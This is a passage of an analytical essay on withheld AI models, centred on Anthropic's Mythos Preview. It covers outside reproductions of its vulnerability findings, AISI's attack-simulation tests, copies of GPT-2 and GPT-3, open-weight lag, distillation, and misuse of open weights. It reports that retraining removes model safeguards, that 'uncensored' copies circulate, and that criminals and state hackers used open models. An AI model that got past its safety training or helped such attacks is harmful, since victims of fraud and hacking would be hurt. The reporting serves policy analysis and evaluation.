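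Three days later, Semgrep, which makes tools for scanning code, reported a contrary result in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and the open-source Qwen 3.6-plus, on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. It ran each model eight times with a whole file and eight times with only the function (a self-contained piece of code) that held the flaw. Semgrep concluded that none of the models found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints".

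| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The flawed code, with background | Found by 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full, 1 nearly |
| Vidoc | The right file, divided into pieces | Both models, 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | The right file, whole | No full answer in 40 runs | No full answer in 40 runs |
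| Semgrep | The flawed function alone | No full answer, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly right in 8 of 8 runs each | Opus 4.6 and Qwen fully right in 1 of 8 runs each, partly right in the rest |

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. For a full mark on FreeBSD, Semgrep required the model to name the right function as its main finding and to give a particular size or limit. When given the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named it and part of the mechanism every time but did not get full marks. Vidoc counted a run as exact if the model reached the same root cause, so it might have counted some of these runs as exact.

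Opus 4.6's results on the whole OpenBSD file are harder to reconcile. It found the flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs but in none of Semgrep's eight. The most likely explanation is that Vidoc divided the file among agents. Each agent concentrated on a small piece, so its task was nearly the same as that of a model given one function by Semgrep. Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in every run when Semgrep gave it only one function. If this explanation is right, Semgrep's figures support Fort's view that the setup around the model matters a great deal. Semgrep similarly concluded that narrowing the search before asking a model works better than giving it a whole file.

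Eight runs are also very few for a method that depends on repetition. If a model has probability $p$ of finding a flaw in one run, the chance that it misses the flaw in all eight independent runs is $(1-p)^8$. For $p = 0.1$ that is 43 per cent, so a model that finds the flaw in one run out of ten would often appear unable to find it at all. Anthropic made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, though it spread them over many files. None of these companies tested Mythos Preview alongside the public models, so their results don't show how it would have done with Semgrep's files and only eight runs.

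### Why finding is harder than confirming

Semgrep argued that discovery is "orders of magnitude harder than verification", comparing them to doing original research and checking someone else's. A person searching a large program for the first time has to decide where to look, what sort of mistake to look for, and which suspicions are worth hours of investigation. Someone who repeats the search after an announcement knows that the flaw exists, roughly where it is, and which answer to count as a success. If a model lists ten suspicions and one is right, it passes in a reproduction, but in a real search somebody would have to investigate all ten.

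Fort accepted much of this from the start. He wrote that his experiments showed only that much of the reasoning was widely available once a system had isolated the code, not that open models could discover and weaponise the FreeBSD flaw by themselves. He later said the first test had given the models the right snippet "with leading context".

Fort's answer, described in *System Over Model*, was a simple scanner that has a cheap model check a program file by file. For each file, the model writes a short briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. AISLE first tested the scanner on the file with Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, using six models and three runs each. Every model found the flaw at least once, and five found it at least twice. On the repaired file, the scanner raised one false alarm in 18 runs, compared with 12 in the earlier test. Some of the models differed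 between the two tests, but the repeated reviews probably account for much of the improvement.

AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of suspected bugs passed the automatic reviews. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with the help of coding assistants, and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The computing for all of AISLE's scans and tests cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time. These new bugs are better evidence than rediscoveries, because nobody had pointed to them, but they don't show that the scanner equals Mythos Preview. The scanner's prompts concentrated on the broad class of mistakes that includes the FreeBSD flaw, and Fort does not claim that it found the harder OpenBSD flaw.

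Another outside researcher used a similar method with more elaborate software. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), an August article from APNIC, the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, he reports that he replicated Anthropic's findings and discovered new vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The flaws Anthropic published had been public for four months by then, so the new ones are again stronger evidence.

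### Does Mythos Preview find more than other models?

One direct comparison on real code came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the result on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract for access but did not receive it. Someone else eventually ran the model on curl and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools, and he called the hype "primarily marketing".

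The comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because earlier tools had found the easier bugs and led to between two and three hundred fixes. Stenberg acknowledged this and added that the model might do better elsewhere. But in a post about the state of curl in late August, AISLE reported that its system had found six further vulnerabilities after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none.

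The research group Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which would save defenders a lot of labour.

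Epoch AI found a clear jump in the ability to build exploits. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval: three to 13 months). Anthropic had also found a jump in its own earlier experiment. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

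The outside tests barely examined this ability. Vidoc did not try to build the FreeBSD exploit. AISLE asked its models how they would approach one, but didn't run anything they proposed. Yet *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says exploits were a main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. That explanation came six weeks after the announcement, but the Firefox figures were public from the first day, so Anthropic did not invent the distinction between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them to answer its critics.

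AISLE's results therefore weaken part of the case for restriction, because defenders and attackers can both start looking for flaws without being given access to a restricted model. But attackers also have to turn flaws into exploits, and if a restricted model is far better at that, withholding it still makes their work harder.

### OpenMythos, a guess at the design

On 19 April the developer Kye Gomez introduced OpenMythos, which he described in a post quoted by Dataconomy as a "theoretical reconstruction" of the model. He published code that defines the structure of a network, without trained weights. Gomez had less to work from than the Brown students who made OpenGPT-2, who had OpenAI's paper and code. *Architecture verified mythology intact*, an outside developer's article, points out that Anthropic had published nothing about how Mythos works and calls OpenMythos one guess among several.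 The project's PyPI page, *OpenMythos*, carries a disclaimer that the project rests on "publicly available research and speculation".

Gomez guessed that Mythos uses a looped network. An ordinary language model passes text once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. OpenMythos has a few ordinary layers, then a block that the text can pass through many times, then some final layers. Each pass through the block uses the same weights, so the model can do more computation on a difficult problem without more parameters. The network also sends each token through only some of its parts, as AISLE's small open-weight models do.

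Researchers could test whether looping helps by training a small version of OpenMythos and comparing it with an ordinary network of the same size. A good result would not show that Anthropic uses looping, because Anthropic could have chosen a different design that also works well.

Even a correct guess at Mythos Preview's structure would show almost nothing about how dangerous the model is. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had the right structure and size but was still far worse than the original. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill in security to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which depend heavily on training. OpenMythos lacks Anthropic's training data and methods, so running it cannot confirm or refute any claim about what Mythos Preview can do.

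### Testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was among the outsiders who got to use the model. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It was the first model to finish, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences.

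AISI repeated the test in May with a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview, and never finished the second. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes out of ten roughly a quarter of the time, so the first simulation alone is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. The results on the second simulation add to that evidence.

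The change of version shows a weakness of testing by invitation, because testers depend on the developer for the right version at the right time. According to Epoch AI, some early evaluations used an internal version noticeably weaker than the one that Glasswing partners received, and people who compared those results with GPT-5.5 understandably saw little difference. Stenberg's experience shows that even a signed contract may not guarantee access, and a government can also intervene. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort writes that an American directive suspended access by non-US nationals worldwide.

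### Which method tests a safety claim better?

Hugh Zhang warned in 2019 that a laboratory could one day call a model too dangerous to show and be lying. Whether such a claim is true matters more for Mythos Preview than it did for GPT-2. If Anthropic exaggerated, organisations outside Glasswing might put off searching their software with tools they already have, a worry Fort raised. If it did not, people who dismiss the warning may be slow to install patches. Either way, people who have to act on a developer's claim have good reason to want it checked independently.

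Anthropic's case rests on two factual claims, that Mythos Preview can carry out serious attacks and that models already available can do much less. Testing the first claim requires running Mythos Preview. AISI ran it and gave other models the same task, so its results are more informative about the model's abilities than anything AISLE, Vidoc or Semgrep could produce without access to it.

Reproduction is more useful for testing whether an ability is exclusive. If a public model finds new flaws without help, the ability is not exclusive. Failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have prompted the models badly or stopped too soon, as the gap between Vidoc's and Semgrep's results for Opus 4.6 suggests. Reproductions are also easier to criticise than AISI's test, which nobody without access to Mythos Preview can rerun. AISLE published its prompts and the models' answers, and Brower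 found the false alarms within two days.

Testing these claims does not require Anthropic to publish the weights. Researchers who study how a network stores facts need access to its internals, but AISI only had to give the model a task and observe the result. The need to check safety claims is therefore a weaker argument for open release here than it was for the studies EleutherAI had in mind. It is a good argument for letting independent testers use the model and publish what they find.

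AISI sells no security software, but all four companies in this dispute had something to gain. Anthropic gets publicity from a model too powerful to release, and it planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens once their credits ran out, five times the price of Opus 4.6. AISLE sells a system that competes with such models, and Fort argues that the system matters more than the model. AISLE also says in a notice on its site that it is joining Cohere, which develops its own language models. Vidoc Security ends its post by arguing that companies need Vidoc. Semgrep recommends combining a language model with the sort of conventional scanning it sells, and admits that the result was welcome.

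These interests are a reason to give more weight to results that go against them. Fort's publication of the 12 false alarms is more persuasive than his later tally of vulnerabilities credited to AISLE and to Anthropic. That tally depends on how hard each company searched and how much it had disclosed. Anthropic's admission that outsiders could not verify some of its claims is credible because it also goes against the company's interests.

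A better test would give Mythos Preview and several public models the same budget to search the same unfamiliar programs. People who sell none of the models would then count the real flaws and the false alarms. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding source-code vulnerabilities that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects. Such a body could run the comparison without anyone publishing the weights.

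## What reproduction cost, how close it came and how long it took

The table below compares seven outside responses to a withheld model. Two are reproductions of GPT-3 by groups with far more money than EleutherAI. Meta built OPT-175B, and BigScience, a large research collaboration that Hugging Face organised, built BLOOM. The delay runs from the developer's announcement of the original model.

| Withheld model | Who responded | What they had to work from | Computing and its source | How close they came | Delay | Published? |
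|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Connor Leahy | OpenAI's paper and sampling code | Google lent about $43,000 worth | Much worse, with perplexity 2 to 13 times as high | 4 months | Only after OpenAI had released the original |
| GPT-2 | Gokaslan and Cohen (OpenGPT-2) | The same, plus GROVER's training code | Google lent about $50,000 worth | Similar perplexity on most tests, by their own account | 6 months | Yes |
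| GPT-3 | EleutherAI (GPT-NeoX-20B) | OpenAI's paper | CoreWeave supplied 96 GPUs | 11% of the size | 20 months | Yes, with the training text |
| GPT-3 | Meta (OPT-175B) | OpenAI's paper and part of EleutherAI's Pile | Meta's own | Same size, and comparable by Meta's own account | 2 years | To researchers who applied |
| GPT-3 | BigScience (BLOOM) | OpenAI's paper and other published research | A French public supercomputer | Similar size, but trained on many languages | Just over 2 years | Yes |
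| Mythos Preview | AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep | Anthropic's accounts of a few repaired flaws | Models already available, for modest fees | Found some of the same flaws, mostly with help | 2 to 10 days | They made no new model |
| Mythos Preview | Kye Gomez (OpenMythos) | Nothing from Anthropic about the design | None | An untrained guess | 12 days | Code only |

Larger models took longer to copy and needed more computing. A full-size copy of GPT-2 was online after six months and used computing worth about $50,000. Copying GPT-3 took about two years and computing worth millions of dollars. Only Meta trained its copy on its own chips, and everyone else needed a sponsor.

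Reproduction also depended on what the developer had disclosed. OpenAI published papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so outsiders knew roughly what to build. Anthropic published nothing comparable about Mythos Preview, so outsiders could only test its results or guess at its design.

The claims about how closely each reproduction matched the original are the least reliable part of the table, because the OpenGPT-2 and OPT-175B teams evaluated their own models, as Leahy had before OpenAI helped him.

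### Code, data and weights

A developer can withhold the training code, the training text or the weights, and each omission hinders reproduction in a different way. In 2022 Ben Cottier studied how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to another. He compared nine such models, recorded what each developer had disclosed and why, and questioned some people who had worked on such models. Then he estimated how much sooner a project would have finished with a particular piece that it lacked. Each estimate has a 90 per cent interval, the range he was 90 per cent confident contained the true value.

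| Piece | Project | Time saved if public | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for training GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Code for training GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset, and code to process it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's training settings (OpenAI did publish these) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |

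For the first figure, Cottier looked at how long EleutherAI had worked on its own code. The volunteers worked on it regularly from December 2020 until they released the model in February 2022. Ready-made code would have saved them much of that time, though they would still have needed to adapt it to their hardware. For Meta, he used the project's logbook, which covers about 11 weeks. He based the data estimate on the only step whose length he knew, removing duplicates from the Pile, which took several days. He assumed that the whole job took at least ten times as long.

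Cottier's figures are educated guesses, and he said he was highly uncertain about them. Most of EleutherAI's volunteers worked far less than full time, so two months might represent only a few weeks of labour. But the difference between the two groups is plausible, because Meta already employed people who could write such code. By his figures, the lack of code delayed the volunteers about four times as long as it delayed Meta. Withholding code therefore mostly slows down people with little money or experience. The two student copies of GPT-2 fit this pattern, since the better one used GROVER's code.

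Withholding training data delays others by a few weeks, and probably only once, because the first outsider to publish a substitute removes most of the obstacle for everyone who comes later. EleutherAI assembled and published the Pile without any funding, and Meta then used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week.

Having the code and data from the start would have saved the volunteers about three months out of 20, even if they could not have worked on both at the same time. They presumably spent much of the remaining time finding chips and learning how to use them.

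OpenAI gave copiers some help by listing GPT-3's hyperparameters in its paper, settings such as the learning rate that Leahy had had to guess for GPT-2. EleutherAI based its own settings on them because it could not afford to search for good values with a model of 20 billion parameters. Cottier estimated that knowing the hyperparameters saves 8 per cent of the computing needed to copy a model like GPT-3 (1 to 20 per cent), or about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million). That implies a total computing cost of very roughly $5.5 million. Almost every developer he studied published such details, partly, he thought, because good researchers want others to see and credit their work. He concluded that these details did more to spread the technology than the code, data and weights that developers published later.

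If a developer withholds a model's weights, anyone reproducing it must pay the full cost of training. Cottier did not think that publishing weights a year or two late helped the leading laboratories, which had built better models by then. He guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM would advance performance on practical tasks by half a month (zero to two months). He also expected their release to at least double the amount of relevant research, because running a model costs far less than training one. He was studying how quickly other people learn to build such models, but for someone who only wants to use one, the weights matter much more than the hyperparameters.

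### Why the richer groups took two years

Meta's logbook covers 11 weeks, but OPT-175B appeared two years after GPT-3. Training therefore accounts for little of the delay. Meta had the chips and the staff, so I think it probably decided late to build the model rather than struggled with a hard problem.

Both groups gave reasons similar to EleutherAI's. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access was holding back work on robustness, bias and toxicity. BigScience said that academics and non-profits found it hard to study, or even use, models that only a few industrial laboratories could build.

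Cottier expected such reactions to continue for at least five years. He gave a 70 per cent chance that some developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread such models, and he named Meta as a candidate. Four years later, at least one developer is still doing this. However, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Meta has moved from its open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark. Nearly all the largest and strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from China.

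Open developers have also begun to delay publishing weights after they announce a model. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but waited 96 days after announcing Llama 3.1 to publish its weights. RedMonk finds that these delays are generally getting longer, and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety reviews to business.

### Retraining GPT-2 for $73

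The price of matching an old model falls quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPUs for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip per hour:

$$32 \times 168 \times \$8 \approx \$43{,}000.$$

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, has repeatedly beaten that figure. The $20 run of 2024 that Willison described was only for the smallest GPT-2. In January 2026 Karpathy reported passing the full-size model's score in 3.04 hours on a server with eight GPUs, for about $73. In the note that Willison (2026) quoted, he said the cost had fallen by a factor of 600 over seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Five days later the leaderboard of his project, *nanochat*, showed a time of 2.76 hours, which would cost about $66 at the same rental price.

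Karpathy trained a new model with newer methods rather than copying GPT-2. He trained it until it scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests (0.2585 against 0.2565). Two models with the same CORE score can still differ in what they write.

If the cost of matching GPT-3 had fallen at the same rate since 2020, it would now be

$$\frac{\$5.5\text{ million}}{2.5^{6}} \approx \$23{,}000.$$

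This is only an illustration, because the starting figure is rough and people competed to cut the cost of GPT-2 in particular. But a fall of roughly that size would let a university department afford a model that once needed a large company.

### How far behind are open models now?

Cheap copies of old models do not show how soon outsiders can match a new one. For that, researchers measure the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates it from a general index of ability. If an open model $m$ has score $s(m)$ and its weights come out on date $t(m)$, then

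$$\text{lag}(m) = t(m) - \min\{\,t(c) : s(c) \ge s(m)\,\},$$

where $c$ ranges over the closed models that the public can use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and by then the gap had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so any figure depends partly on when the researcher looks.

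Epoch AI put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and at four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag, 4.4 months, in the length of task that a model can complete, which the research group METR measures by how long the task takes a skilled person. It also finds that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as open models can.

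The lag looks longer for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI also used to test Mythos Preview, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

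CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's measurement for the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
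|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The October figure does not show that the cyber gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. The lag also varies between other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It also reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

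These figures may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This earlier private progress matters most for a withheld model, because the lag is measured only from when the public can use something as good. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

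### Anthropic's own release came first

Anthropic offered the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, before outsiders had caught up. The release came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (about 9 June 2026, or 63 days after the announcement, by Raschka's figures). OpenAI had taken nine months to release all of GPT-2.

Open-weight models took longer. No public closed model before Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on this general index, so an open-weight model must have overtaken Fable 5 by 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still not have been able to build exploits as well as Mythos Preview, because open models seem to be much further behind on cyber tasks. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic offered only gated access to Fable 5.

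### Training on a model's answers

Once the public can use a closed model, a copier can send it many questions, save the answers, and train another model to predict them. This method is called distillation. GPT-2 also learned by predicting text, but its text came from web pages rather than another model. Good answers are better training data than most web pages because they show how to solve the problems the copier cares about. The copier doesn't need the developer's paper, code or training text, but still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

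Rivals cannot use distillation on a model they cannot query. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview in April 2026, so most rivals had no ready way to collect its answers. Most of the lags in the table are between open models and closed models that the public could already use. If distillation has helped open developers keep up, a developer that keeps its model entirely private may stay ahead for longer than those lags.

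How much distillation has helped is disputed, and several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then published a letter against restricting open models, and that 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so a day later. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

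The law gives developers only limited help against distillation. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so developers complain instead that distillation breaks their terms of service. That complaint applies to whoever held the account, and someone who later downloads the finished copy may never have agreed to those terms.

Developers have therefore turned to technical defences. Many closed models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can hide that reasoning so that copiers see only the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published in November 2026, says that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this, and that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. The United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in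 Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. These companies depend on others for their chips, as EleutherAI did when it waited for CoreWeave's GPUs.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Raschka's December figure of three months does not yet support that forecast. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, and Moonshot AI had probably done most of its training before the October defences could have much effect.

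## Misuse of openly released models

If people misuse a closed model after its release, the developer can close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This is the core of the misuse objection, and people who publish open models accept much of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, that open models create "unique risks from downstream modifications and unmonitored use".

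### Why a release is hard to correct

Published weights can't be recalled, so a release that does no harm at first may still do harm later. Developers test a model before they publish it, but other people keep writing software that makes it more capable. AISLE's scanner, for instance, seems to have got far fewer false alarms from cheap models by making them review their own findings. Anyone who publishes weights therefore has to judge what the model will do with tools that don't exist yet.

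The developer also can't monitor how people use the weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computer sends the developer nothing, and misuse is discovered only if a victim or an investigator finds traces of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, lists monitoring after release as an unsolved problem.

Safeguards inside the model are the remaining protection, and people can train them away. Developers usually add them late, by teaching a model that has already learned from its training text to refuse certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work that compares the result to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. They report that existing safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer. Circuit Breaking, one of the strongest methods available, scrambles the way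 a finished model processes harmful subjects, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on text from Wikipedia. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore remove the protection by accident.

People who want to misuse an open model do not have to do this training themselves, because others publish "uncensored" copies. Downloading these copies can be risky. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that someone had rigged five of them to infect the computers of people who ran them, and that the five had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by late November.

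The actual harm from open weights depends on how many people want to misuse a model and whether it is useful to them. GPT-2's developers guessed at both in 2019.

### What OpenAI feared and what happened

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, ran OpenAI's policy team when the company withheld GPT-2. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) revisited the misuses OpenAI had listed in 2019, such as misleading news and phishing. He found that all of them had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and that they had mattered less than he expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models had been churning out low-grade text for money, which OpenAI had not listed.

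Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of itself would do with the technology, because few organisations, even intelligence agencies, resemble OpenAI. Misuse became common only once the models were easy to use, which for text meant websites such as ChatGPT. This complicates the objection to open release, because ChatGPT is a closed service and most people would find a bare file of weights hard to use. But anyone can build an easy interface for an open model, and its developer can't stop them. Clark gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generation model for which other people wrote simple interfaces.

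He also thought that OpenAI's caution had backfired. He suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. This explanation fits Leahy's account of the mystique that OpenAI's refusal gave the model. Clark also lists GROVER, which fits less well because its developers wanted to build a detector and restricted their own largest model.

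Clark is a good witness in one respect, because he was criticising a decision he had helped to make. But he gives no figures for any of the misuses, and he would have had the same impression if misuse had gone undetected. He was also writing in mid-2024, before hackers had models that could carry out long tasks by themselves. The only 2019 proposal he still fully supported was for governments to monitor AI's spread and its effects on society. Governments did not do this, so there is less evidence to check his impression against.

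### GPT-4chan

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI published in 2021, was misused in two well-known cases. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who makes YouTube videos, fine-tuned it to imitate /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. According to *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, he used a public dataset of more than 134 million posts, so he didn't have to collect the text himself.

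Kilcher then had bots post on the board using the model, which he called GPT-4chan. The Gradient reports that they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. That is about one every six seconds, and Kilcher said they made up more than 10 per cent of the board's posts that day. Users were confused at first but soon recognised the bots by how often they posted.

In 2019, Eric Zelikman worried that a machine could produce endless varied comments that seemed to come from a crowd. GPT-4chan showed that one person could do this with a free model and free data. It is poor evidence that such comments change anyone's mind, because the bots wrote hateful posts on a board already full of them, and Kilcher was not trying to persuade its readers of anything in particular. A more patient operator would post less often and be harder to spot.

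Researchers condemned the experiment. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* says Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford led the protest. The Next Web quotes Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who wrote that the experiment would never pass an ethics board, and Roman Ring of DeepMind, who said it was "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge. Ring's remark is speculation, but Oakden-Rayner's complaint holds even if nobody was harmed, because the forum's users had not agreed to take part.

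Kilcher had also published the fine-tuned weights on Hugging Face. In the discussion on the model's page (*ykilcher/gpt-4chan*), he challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm from the download that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" could not have caused. Fortune (2022) reports that he had already asked her twice. His question about the weights was fair, because the known harm came from his bots, which he could have run without publishing anything. But he took the availability of GPT-J for granted. EleutherAI's release of that model let him make the bots so cheaply, and once it was public EleutherAI had no way to stop him.

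Hugging Face cut off access to the model after more than 1,000 downloads. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. A site that distributes models has some power over them, and Hugging Face used it within days, but by then people had already put copies elsewhere.

### WormGPT

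The other case involved crime. In July 2023 Daniel Kelley, a reformed hacker working with the email security company SlashNext, described WormGPT, a tool that a seller was advertising on underground forums. In *WormGPT*, Kelley (2023) presented it as a danger to companies because criminals could use it for business email compromise, a fraud in which they pose as a manager or supplier and ask an employee to send money. Security Affairs quotes SlashNext as saying that the tool was based on GPT-J and that the seller offered it as a criminal's alternative to ChatGPT.

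There is good evidence that someone was promoting such a tool, since SlashNext got access to it, but weaker evidence about what the tool was. According to ReversingLabs, Kelley believed that the developer had trained it on a range of data with an emphasis on malware, but the developer kept the datasets secret. Sellers of criminal software also have an incentive to exaggerate. Google later investigated Xantharox, a toolkit advertised as purpose-built AI for attackers, and found public models whose safeguards had been bypassed, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

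The evidence is thinnest on actual harm. The Record's *By criminals, for criminals* describes the researchers' main example, an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice. Kelley found it remarkably persuasive, which is some reason to expect fraud, but he had asked WormGPT to write it, and no criminal had sent it to anyone. SlashNext sells protection against this sort of email, and Kelley's post closes by inviting readers to try the product.

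If SlashNext was right about GPT-J, the seller was using a two-year-old model that was far weaker than ChatGPT but attractive because it would not refuse requests. GPT-J had no safeguards to remove, because EleutherAI had trained it only to predict text. GPT-4chan did not involve removing safeguards either. Both cases show people adapting open weights in ways the developer could neither see nor stop.

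### Hackers and open-weight models in 2026

More recent reports concern working hackers, some employed by states. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports the findings of TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that obtained scripts and logs from groups affiliated with the Chinese government. One group used the open-weight model DeepSeek to write exploits. Another attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. A third used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 said such groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for their work.

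This is much better evidence than an advertisement on a forum, because it comes from real operations. The doubling in attacks is harder to interpret, because the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often, and TeamT5 could not always tell which model they had used. DeepSeek also runs its models on its own servers for paying customers, so a hacker who uses DeepSeek may not have downloaded the weights. If he used the company's servers, the company could in principle have seen what he was doing.

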